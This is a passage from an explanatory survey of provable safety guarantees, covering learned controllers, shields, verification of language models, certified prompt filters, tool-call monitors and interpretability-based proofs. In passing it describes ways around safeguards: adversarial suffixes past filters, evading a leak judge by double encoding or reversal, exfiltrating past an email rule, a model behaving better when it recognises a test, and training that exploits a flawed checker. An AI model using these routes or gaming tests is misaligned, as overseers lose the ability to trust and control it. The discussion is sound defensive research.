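Sometimes no certificate exists because the controller is unsafe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents a method for altering a trained controller until it passes a reachability check. Such a repair is harder than correcting a single bad output, because the mistake may come several steps before the violation.

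### When the disturbance is random

Limits on the worst gust can be too strict, since some noise has no sensible maximum and extreme values may be very rare. If one knows how likely each disturbance is, one can prove a probability instead. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) introduced a certificate for this, the reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a function V with these properties:

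- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 wherever the machine may start.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1.
- Until the machine reaches its target or V exceeds λ, each step lowers V by at least some fixed amount on average.

V behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with at most £1, never goes into debt and loses on average. The gambler's chance of ever holding £100 is at most 1 in 100, because otherwise the average would be above £1. So with λ = 100, the machine has at least a 99% chance of reaching its target without entering an unsafe state. In general, the chance is at least 1 − 1/λ. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a bound of the same form for machines that move continuously, and trains the controller and the certificate together.

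*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) proves a better formula. It accounts for the minimum number of steps the machine needs to reach an unsafe state, during which V tends to shrink. For one set of values, this raises the guarantee for λ = 100 from 99% to 99.87%.

They could prove less in practice. They tested the method on an agent crossing a square of nine rooms while random noise pushed it about. The method found no guarantee for the whole journey at once. When they divided the journey into shorter trips, they proved success rates of 75.1% and 72.3% for moving from the first room into each of its two neighbours. The guarantees for successive trips multiply, so three trips at 70% each would give only 34%. These figures are lower limits. In the simulated journeys they plotted, the networks trained for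 the shorter trips never hit a wall, although one trained for the whole journey sometimes did. But guarantees this low would be no use for preventing something that must never happen.

### Twelve test systems

Closed-loop verification has its own yearly comparison, part of a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, did on 12 benchmarks. The systems have between 2 and 12 state variables, the numbers that describe the machine at a given moment:

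| System | State variables | Requirement | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | Proved |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | Stay within limits for 20 s, or reach a target within 5 s | Proved for all three controllers |
| Steered vehicle | 4 | Reach a small target within 10 s | Proved |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Keep the angle in range from 0.5 s to 1 s | Proved |
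| Rotating rigid body | 6 | Avoid certain states for 3 s | Proved |
| Drone with four rotors | 12 | Settle at a height of about 1 m within 5 s | Proved |
| Navigating robot | 4 | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | Proved for both controllers |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Stay within limits for up to 1 s | Proved for one controller, false for the other |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | Stay over 100 feet above or below another aircraft for 10 s | Proved for slow descents, false for faster ones |
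| Airplane | 12 | Stay within limits for 2 s | False |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Hold the pole steady from 8 s to 10 s | Proved only for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | No verdict |

The aircraft benchmark includes a model of how the aircraft move, which the ACAS Xu proofs lacked. Its networks are related to the ACAS Xu ones and advise pilots to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above the other and is already descending. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the requirement holds for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and fails for 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, it holds only for the slowest descent. No tool checked every choice the pilot might make, although the original requirement covers them all.

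The number of state variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. CORA verified the 12-variable drone in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed nearly an hour and split the starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach verified it only for a starting region a hundredth as wide in each of six directions, which is a trillionth of the original volume. For the balanced pole, CORA's proof starts from a region 40% as wide in each of four directions, or less than 3% of the volume. That controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the proof has to follow 500 runs of the network. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on spacecraft docking to its speed limit, which varies with distance and isn't linear.

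Training the robot's controller to withstand uncertainty cut CORA's verification time from 412 seconds for the standard controller to 2 seconds. But none of the networks has more than about a thousand units, and the verdicts barely changed from 2025.

Some verdicts also depend on easily overlooked details of the model. Three tools proved the pendulum's requirement for a network that acts every 0.05 seconds. immrax models the network as reacting continuously, which makes the same requirement false. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the smooth motion with a series of small jumps and found the pendulum's requirement false, along with two requirements for the cart that the competition's tools had proved.

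### Overriding the network

Another approach is to leave the network unverified and check its actions as it makes them. A shield lets safe actions through and replaces the rest. On the track with gusts of up to 0.5, a shield could follow this rule:

- If |x + N(x)| ≤ 0.5, use the network's correction.
- Otherwise, use −0.5x.

Either way, the machine is within 0.5 of the middle before the gust and within 1 after it, so it stays on the track whatever the network outputs, even under gusts for which the earlier proof failed. This method applies the judge and default output of Melo and colleagues to a machine. The default needs more care here because it must also leave the machine where it can be kept safe at the next step, and an aircraft, for example, can't simply stop.

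*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) showed how to build shields automatically from a specification and a simplified model of the surroundings. In its experiments, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones. The method's main drawback is that it requires a rough model, made in advance, of which actions are unsafe and when. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks those above a chosen limit, such as 0.001. The tool works in a small grid world with lava to avoid, where a computer can list all the states.

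### A robot with a foundation model

Foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind systems such as chatbots, can let a robot follow spoken or written instructions, but they are far too large for these tools to verify. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides the robot's control system in two. A large model reads camera images and instructions and condenses them into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units uses that list and readings from simple sensors, such as distances to obstacles, to choose the robot's action.

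They verified only the small network. A typical requirement is that it must not choose certain actions when the sensors show an obstacle close by, and this must hold for every list the large model could send. A hallucination in the large model then can't cause a violation. The analysis divides the small network's possible inputs into a certified region, where its actions go straight through, and a remainder, where a shield checks them. In simulation, the results were:

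| Task | Inputs certified | Success without / with shield | Violations without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% |

They also ran a version of the indoor system on a real wheeled robot. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. With only 18 runs, a robot that collides 15% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of finishing without a collision.

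"Certified" also has a weaker meaning here than in the rest of this section. The method relies on random samples, and in the simulations it aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. That percentage counts all possible inputs equally, but a robot encounters some inputs far more often than others. Corsi and colleagues account for this in their bound on violations by multiplying the percentage by a measure of how concentrated the robot's inputs are. If the robot's inputs were spread evenly over a thousandth of the possible inputs, the bound would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. The absence of violations is therefore mostly an experimental result.

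The guarantee also holds only if the sensors work, and it covers only dangers they can measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a rule that a robot shouldn't put a glass cup down near the edge of a table. A distance sensor can't tell a glass cup from any other object, so enforcing that rule would depend on the large model, which nobody has verified.

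## What can be proved about large language models and the agents built on them?

Corsi and colleagues made their robot safer without proving anything about the large model inside it. Similarly, most guarantees for language models concern a filter, an output format or a list of permitted actions, and some hold whatever the model does. Researchers have also proved a few narrow facts about language models themselves, such as how likely a model's answer to one prompt is to pass a fixed check. Some of these results cover models with tens of billions of parameters.

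### Why the usual methods struggle

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In its attention layers, each token collects information from other tokens. The network gives each of the K tokens a score and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

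It then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. The weights and the values both depend on the input, and raising one score lowers the weights of all the other tokens.

Suppose two tokens have values 1 and 0, and each score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A verifier that uses only these ranges has to allow for any output from 0.12 to 0.88. But if the scores start out equal and every permitted change to the input moves both by the same amount, the output is always exactly 0.5.

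In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) give a fast way to compute the exact worst case of the softmax step when each score can vary within a given range. In the worst case, every score is at one end of its range. That leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K tokens, but after sorting the tokens by value, only K + 1 need checking. They tested the method on small image classifiers with a single attention layer. For a classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones, it raised the share of images proved robust from 20% to 78% when each pixel could change by up to 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. No sound method that uses only the ranges can bound the softmax step more tightly, yet in a test on artificial data, the share proved robust fell from 18% with four tokens to zero with 32. Prompts often contain thousands of tokens. Tumlin and colleagues' verifier,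 NNV3, supports eight kinds of network, but not transformers.

Text also makes it harder to choose a useful set of inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. For images, verifiers cover all the pictures within a small distance of a given one, but distance is a much weaker guide to similarity of meaning in text. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a good paraphrase may keep the meaning even though nearly every word changes.

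A model's output becomes part of its next input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, explains that this lets a transformer use its own text as memory, by writing down the state of a calculation and reading it back at the next step. With no limit on the length of the text, it can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved this for transformers with softmax attention. Rice's theorem therefore applies to such systems as it does to ordinary programs. Real systems stop after a fixed number of tokens, which makes verification possible in principle but leaves an enormous number of cases to check.

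Harmful text has no exact definition either, so *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses an "oracle", which is any program that checks a finished response and always gives the same verdict on it. The oracle could search for a forbidden phrase or be another AI model. A proof can then show how often responses pass the oracle, but it doesn't cover any kinds of harm the oracle misses.

### How hard the problem is in theory

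One of the simplest questions about a transformer is whether any input makes it produce a certain output, such as "approve". Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that no algorithm can always answer this question, even for transformers that read a text once and never feed their output back in.

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that two attention layers are enough to cause the problem, even if the network ignores word order. Such a network can check equations about how often each token appears. For example, it could accept a text exactly when x² − 2y² = 1, where x is the number of times "cat" appears and y is the number of times "dog" does. A text with "cat" three times and "dog" twice would be accepted. Finding out whether such a network accepts any text requires knowing whether its equation has a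 whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide that for every equation.

These proofs assume that texts can be arbitrarily long and that the network's numbers become more precise as the text grows. Real computers store each number with a fixed number of bits. That makes the question decidable, but Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that answering it can still take exponential time.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves an even worse result for a simplified transformer in which each token attends to just one other. Under standard assumptions, the time needed for verification can grow doubly exponentially, because a small network can count up to 2^(2ᴺ), with N roughly proportional to its size. At N = 6, that is 18 billion billion. The shortest text that triggers a certain output may be about that long, which is too long to find by testing but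 also too long for anyone to type.

A limit on prompt length is therefore realistic, and it makes the problem easier, though still hard. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, consider a model that knows a secret. If someone finds a prompt that extracts the secret, anyone can confirm this by running the model. Proving that no prompt within the length limit can extract the secret is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. This is true even for some networks with two attention layers and one attention head in each.

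Feng and Stiller also identify an easier case, in which an algorithm can find the most dangerous prompt by building it up piece by piece. In this case, only the last layer can attend to the whole prompt, and it has a single head. Every earlier layer attends to a few neighbouring tokens, and the network has only two possible outputs. The language models people use generally have many layers that attend to the whole prompt, each with many heads.

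Chatbots usually choose words at random, which makes verification even harder. One leaked response shows that a leak is possible, but not that leaks happen more often than some permitted rate. Determining that exactly may require counting all the random choices that lead to a leak, for every prompt.

Like the earlier hardness results for ReLU networks, these are worst-case results, and they do not rule out proofs that rely on knowing how a particular network works internally.

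### What researchers have proved about large models

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP, the verifiers' annual competition, have about 70,000 parameters. Proofs about much larger transformers exist, but they cover different properties.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a language model with 145 million parameters whose output is proved, for every input, to change by less than ten times any change in the numbers that represent the input. However, the model's accuracy on internet text is only 21%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the proved limit from 10 to 10²⁶⁴, which is far too large to be useful. Even a proof of the smaller limit doesn't establish whether the model's text is harmful.

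BEAVER works with much larger models. Wadhwa and colleagues used it on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, which appear to be the largest about which anyone has proved a safety-related property. Given one prompt and one oracle, BEAVER calculates limits on the probability that the model's response will pass. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty response, which has probability 1.
2. Take the most likely unresolved response. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add all the resulting longer responses to the list.
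3. If it is finished, run the oracle and record whether it passes.
4. Repeat until the limits are tight enough or time runs out.

Suppose responses with a total probability of 0.55 have passed so far and responses with a total of 0.25 have failed. The remaining 0.20 could pass or fail, so the true probability of passing is between 0.55 and 0.75. If a developer requires at least 0.9, this already proves the prompt is too risky.

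Proving that a prompt is safe is much harder, because the verifier must account for nearly all the possible responses. If a model assigns 90% probability to each token in a 100-token response, the whole response has a probability of about 0.003%. Covering 99% of the total probability would take more than 37,000 responses that likely, and most are less likely.

Wadhwa and colleagues therefore report mainly on risk. They tested models for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sound sampling-based method did. They also applied BEAVER to random samples of prompts that surround a request with hostile instructions. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of such prompts are risky for each model on each test.

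These results concern the models themselves, which matters when anyone can download the weights, because users can then remove any filter the developer put around the model.

### Statistical certificates

Developers can also test a model on random prompts and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. If the model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes 10,000 independent tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% whenever p is greater than about 0.0003. So if all 10,000 tests pass, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%.

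That still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a failure. The certificate also covers only prompts drawn the same way as the tests, but attackers look for unusual prompts, and ordinary users may start asking about new things. A model that can recognise a test and behaves better during it would completely break the assumption that tests represent real use. This is one of the cases that people worried about loss of control most want to rule out.

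Feng and Stiller measured how much random testing can miss. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to memorise made-up 16-character secrets and then to refuse to reveal them. They wrote 4,096 prompts for each secret by combining eight options for each of four features, such as the role the user claims to have and the format of the answer. Because the set is small, they could run every prompt and find out which ones got the model to reveal the secret.

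Of the 48 combinations of model version and secret, 30 leaked in response to at least one of the 4,096 prompts. In 13 of those 30, no more than seven prompts caused a leak. An auditor who tried 256 prompts at random would miss every leak in about 41% of the 30 cases. If only one prompt caused a leak, the auditor would need to try 3,892 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Even if none of the 256 prompts caused a leak, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than 46 of the 4,096 would.

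For the other 18 combinations, running all 4,096 prompts amounts to a proof by exhaustion that none of them extracts the secret. The models always chose the most likely next token, so there was no randomness to account for. But the proof holds only for the computing set-up Feng and Stiller used. When they processed the same prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time, 342 individual results changed, and one secret that had been safe leaked. Rounding errors that depend on batch size, like those Szász and colleagues exploited, can cause such differences.

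### Filters with a guarantee

Many companies use a filter, often a smaller neural network, to block harmful requests before they reach the main model. Attackers can sometimes get a request past the filter by adding a string of nonsense to it. Erase-and-Check, a method published in 2024, gives a guarantee against this. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then with the last token removed, then with the last two removed, and so on, up to some number d of tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

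If the attacker added at most d tokens to the end, one of the versions is the original request, so any request that the filter would have blocked stays blocked. If the filter catches 95% of harmful requests without the attack, it catches at least 95% of them under it.

Extra checks also produce more false alarms. With d = 20, the filter runs 21 times. If each run had an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, the method would block 19% of harmless prompts. It also needs far more computation if attackers can insert tokens anywhere. For a 100-token prompt with up to three insertions, the filter would have to check 166,751 versions.

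Randomised smoothing protects a filter by taking a vote over many randomly altered copies of the prompt. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and each copy keeps a random ten of them and hides the rest. An attacker who replaces one token affects only the copies that include it, or 10% of all possible copies. If 70% of the copies originally lead to a "harmful" verdict, at least 60% still do. Replacing two tokens affects about 19.1% of the copies, so at least 50.9% still lead to that verdict, which is a majority. Replacing three affects 27.3%, which could change the result, so the filter's verdict is certified against any two replacements but not against three.

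Nobody runs every possible copy, so the 70% is estimated from a sample and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Hiding most of a prompt also makes the prompt harder to judge. Neither method covers an attacker who rewrites the whole request in different words, because each guarantee holds only up to a set number of changed tokens.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi point out that Erase-and-Check certifies the wrapper around the language model but proves nothing about what the model does with a request that gets through. Melo and colleagues propose a judge that also filters the model's output. Feng and Stiller describe the same guarantee for leaks, and it holds for every prompt and model, provided nobody can bypass the filter.

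But a judge can miss things. Feng and Stiller's own test for leaks checks only for the secret itself and for versions encoded once in base64, a common way of encoding data as text. A model could evade it by encoding the secret twice or spelling it backwards.

### Output that follows a grammar

Before a language model picks its next token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model can set some of these probabilities to zero. If it does so for every token that would break a given grammar, the model can only produce text that follows the grammar.

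Suppose an agent's commands must have the form `read(file)` or `list(folder)`, and software blocks any token that would break this form. After `re`, for example, it allows only tokens that continue towards `read(`. The empty text is the start of a valid command, and after each permitted token the text is still the start of one or is complete. By induction, any command the model finishes is valid, so the model can never write the command `delete(file)`, whatever its weights or prompt.

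This proof concerns the code that chooses the tokens. It assumes that the code implements the grammar correctly, and that any program receiving the commands ignores those cut off at the length limit. The guarantee covers only the form of the output. The model may still read the wrong file, and if the grammar allows only "approve" and "reject", it can still approve something dangerous. No grammar describes all harmless English text and nothing else.

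### Rules for an agent's tools

An agent acts by sending requests, known as tool calls, to ordinary software that can read files, send emails or run programs. Conventional code can check each call before carrying it out, much as a shield checks a robot's actions. AgentSpec and RvLLM, two systems from 2025, take a similar approach. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe them as monitors that enforce explicit conditions on an agent's actions or sequences of actions.

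Rules about sequences are especially useful, because reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be fine on their own. Suppose a company wants to make sure that once an agent has opened a confidential file, it never sends an email outside the company. The code needs to remember one value, c, which starts at 0:

- When the agent opens a file marked confidential, set c to 1.
- When the agent tries to send an email to an outside address, refuse if c is 1.

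No instruction sets c back to 0, so c stays 1 after the agent opens a confidential file, and the code refuses every outside email from then on. The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds even if the model is trying to get around the rule or has been tricked by something it read.

It assumes that all the agent's emails go through this code, that someone has marked the right files as confidential, and that each tool does only what its description says. The rule also covers only email, so an agent could still copy the file's contents into a calendar invitation or a public web page, or pass them to a second agent whose own c is still 0. A stricter rule could block all outgoing data, but then the agent might not be able to do its job.

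Some rules of this kind bear directly on loss of control. For example, a rule can forbid an agent to edit the file that lists its own permissions, or to start a copy of itself through a certain tool. Both rules are easy to state, and code can enforce them if the code and the operating system it runs on are correct.

### Answers that come with a proof

Sometimes a model can prove that its answer is right, so nobody has to trust the model. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call such a model "self-proving" in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. They trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to prove to a separate checking program that each answer is correct.

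For example, a model might answer that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. Dividing both numbers by 21 confirms that it is a common divisor, but there could be a larger one. To rule that out, the model can supply the numbers −3 and 7, because

−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left side, so it must divide 21 and can't be larger than 21. Checking the equation takes two multiplications and an addition, and it doesn't matter how the model found the numbers.

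In general, the checking program may ask the model several questions, some of them chosen at random, before it accepts or rejects the answer. Amit and colleagues require two things of the program:

- For every input, there is some way to get the correct answer accepted.
- For every input and every wrong answer, the chance of acceptance is at most some small number s, whatever the model does.

The limit on wrong answers holds even for a model with unlimited computing power and access to the program's code. If s is one half, repeating the check 20 times with fresh random choices brings the limit below one in a million.

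The guarantee that the model can produce proofs is weaker and holds only on average over inputs like those it was trained for. If 90% of its answers are accepted and s is 1%, then at least 89% are correct. On an unfamiliar input, the model may fail to prove anything. The user then has no answer but is still very unlikely to accept a wrong one.

Amit and colleagues give two ways to train such a model. It can imitate examples of successful exchanges with the checking program, or it can practise with the program and learn from its successful attempts. Practice works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so they suggest starting with imitation. They regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of the second method. If the checking program is sound, a model can hardly ever earn the reward with a wrong answer, but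 if the program has a flaw, training may teach the model to exploit it.

Each proof here covers only one answer. That is enough for many uses in mathematics and programming, and Amit and colleagues note that systems that write Lean proofs fit their definition. In theory, such exchanges can settle any yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, but the model might take impossibly long to produce its side of the exchange. "Doubly efficient" proofs keep the work manageable for both sides, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper supported by the UK AISI Alignment Project, proposes using them for AI safety.

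All of these methods need an exact definition of a correct answer, such as the one for the greatest common divisor. If someone asks a model whether a plan to reorganise a power grid is safe, a program can check calculations about voltages and loads, but people have to decide which calculations would show that the plan is safe.

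## Can understanding a network's internals make proofs feasible?

Bollig's first network computes the larger of two numbers, and the proof about it has only two cases because the weights follow a plan that a person can read. Training doesn't produce such a plan, so verifiers split the possible inputs into cases, often far too many to check. If researchers could work out what method a trained network uses, they could write a proof that follows the method and skips most of the cases.

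*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to reverse engineer a model's weights into algorithms that people can understand, and tests whether this understanding makes proofs shorter.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one single-head attention layer and none of the ReLU-style layers that language models also contain. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, which is few enough to test them all. These tests show that the models are right 99.92% of the time on average, and this true accuracy can be compared with what each proof guarantees.

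Every proof gives a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas local robustness concerns only inputs near a given one. Each proof consists of a calculation on the model's weights and a general argument that its result never exceeds the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

They analyzed one model's internals, found a simple method, and confirmed that the other models use the same one. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, wherever the two appear in the list. The model then copies the numbers into its output in proportion to these weights. Given 40, 39, 39 and 39, for example, 40 gets 3.4 parts out of 6.4, or 53%, and the three 39s share the other 47%, so the model narrowly answers 40.

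This makes a shorter proof possible. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't do more to cause an error than the worst of them could alone. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the one in last place (where the model outputs its answer) and one other. It needs about a four-millionth of the operations that brute force does, and still guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy.

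Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all. These are some of them, with the guarantees averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without allowing for parts that vary together | 2 million | 34.9% |
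| Use the whole mechanism and simplify one more part | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error this causes | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The third and fourth proofs differ in only one step. The weaker proof bounds two parts of a score separately, as interval propagation does, and so ignores how they vary together. The stronger proof doubled the guarantee by moving the portion of the second part that depends on what the two parts have in common into the first part before bounding them.

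Shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the network, which Gross and colleagues measured by counting the numbers each proof strategy left unexplained. This count fell from about a billion for brute force to about 8,000 for the proof that used the whole mechanism. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models that followed the described mechanism more closely. A proof can therefore also test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose, because a vague or inaccurate account of a network won't yield a tight bound.

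But the guarantees are weak by the standards of safety. Even the 95.3% proof allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers, though the models make about 13,000. If one wrong answer in a million could be disastrous, none of the short proofs would help.

### How small errors add up

The guarantees drop because of what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A model computes how much attention to give each part of its input by multiplying several matrices, which are tables of weights. Each matrix is roughly a very simple one plus a small remainder that looks like noise. In the trained models, these remainders have little effect on the result. But a proof that replaces each matrix with its simple version must assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way, which gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error and makes the guarantee worthless.

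Suppose a proof has to bound the sum of 10,000 errors, each either 0.001 or −0.001. If they all have the same sign, the total is 10 or −10. If the signs are independent, the size of the total is usually around 0.1. The proof has to allow for a total of 10 in either direction unless it can show that the signs aren't aligned, and the obvious way to show that is to add up all 10,000 errors, which is the work the short proof was meant to avoid.

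These models have one layer, and the problem is likely to get worse with each added layer. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up in a network. If they are right, a better theorem prover wouldn't help much, because there would be no short proof for it to find. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens.

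### Proving that a circuit matches its network

Understanding a network can help researchers prove things about it, and they can also use proofs to check whether their understanding is right. Researchers who study networks' internals often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for its behaviour on some task. To test a candidate circuit, they typically hold the rest of the network at fixed values, such as zero, and see whether the outputs stay about the same on a set of examples. This doesn't show whether the outputs would stay about the same on inputs outside the set.

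Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier instead. They require that

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z within a small distance of the chosen examples. To prove it, they join the network and the circuit into one double network that feeds the same input to both, and have α,β-CROWN, the winner of the verification competition, put a limit on the difference. Their program starts with the whole network and tries leaving out one part at a time. It drops a part only if the verifier can prove that the rest still matches.

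They compared this with the usual method of testing on samples, using small image classifiers of the kind that appear in the competition:

| Images | Parts in circuit, sampled / verified | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
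| Traffic signs | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits match by construction, since the program never accepts one without a proof. The more interesting result is how often the sampled circuits fail, although they are nearly the same size and take less than a second to find.

A second guarantee concerns the fixed values assigned to the rest of the network. Setting them to zero is arbitrary, and zeros may never occur in practice. Hadad and colleagues therefore prove that the circuit still gives about the right output when the rest of the network takes any values that some input in the region could produce. Circuits found by fixing the rest of the network at zero or average values met this condition between 33% and 63% of the time.

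The third guarantee is that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. This is tricky to define because parts that can't be removed one at a time can sometimes be removed together. Suppose three parts of a network contribute b, a and a, each of which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if their sum is odd and 0 otherwise. The two a's cancel, so the output is always b. Removing any single part breaks the circuit, so a program that tries one at a time will keep all three, even though it could remove both a's together. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding parts to a matching circuit never spoils the match, then a circuit from which no single part can be removed has no removable group of parts either. They also give conditions under which their first two guarantees together ensure that adding parts never spoils the match.

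These proofs would let later proofs analyze the circuit instead of the network. If δ is 1 and someone proves that the circuit's score is always at least 5 in the same region, the network's score must be at least 4 there. But the verifier has to process the original network along with the circuit, so the method doesn't work for networks that verifiers can't handle. The proofs also don't show that anybody has understood the circuit correctly, or that what it does is safe.

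### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, drew a more radical conclusion from it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with why the network works. This often means proving that something has no pattern, which is notoriously hard. For example, when ARC wrote the essay, it considered a proof that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros out of reach. Yet a tenth is the obvious estimate, because nobody knows of a reason for any digit to be more common than the others.

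ARC wants to apply this kind of reasoning to networks. A heuristic explanation starts by assuming there is no pattern, adds whatever patterns people or programs have found, and produces a best estimate. Unlike a proof, it can be revised when someone points out another pattern.

The main assumption is the presumption of independence, which treats events as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, and each has a probability of one in a million. Say the conditions are that an AI attempts something harmful and that each of two monitors happens to be out of order at that moment. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

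10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating this by running the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million.

Now suppose someone discovers that the AI always makes its attempt when both monitors are down. The first condition no longer reduces the risk, and the estimate rises to 10⁻¹². If a single fault also disables both monitors, the estimate rises to 10⁻⁶. A proof that used only the three separate probabilities would have had to allow for both possibilities, so it could not have established a bound below 10⁻⁶.

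ARC tried the approach on the same task of finding the largest number. Its explanation roughly follows the 95.3% proof, but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. The resulting estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the guarantees were.

An estimate also needs a standard for judging the explanation behind it. ARC proposes adding the surprise of the explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the behaviour once the explanation is known. Its example is a circuit with eight inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, the output for each of the 256 possible inputs is as surprising as the result of a coin toss, or one bit, for a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an "or", which is true three times out of four on random inputs, cuts the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that the bottom half of the circuit computes the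 exact opposite of the top half cuts it to 23 and leaves nothing to explain, because "X or not X" is always true. The best explanation in this case is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that to be so in general.

ARC's explanations needn't make sense to people either. They may be as large as the network itself, and a program would read them. *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, gives some idea of why ARC doesn't rely on human understanding. ARC offers even these small networks as challenging tests for anyone who hopes to understand a network completely.

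### Estimating rare failures

The most important use ARC has in mind is estimating the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests. Developers could then train a model to reduce that probability, even if they had never seen the failure.

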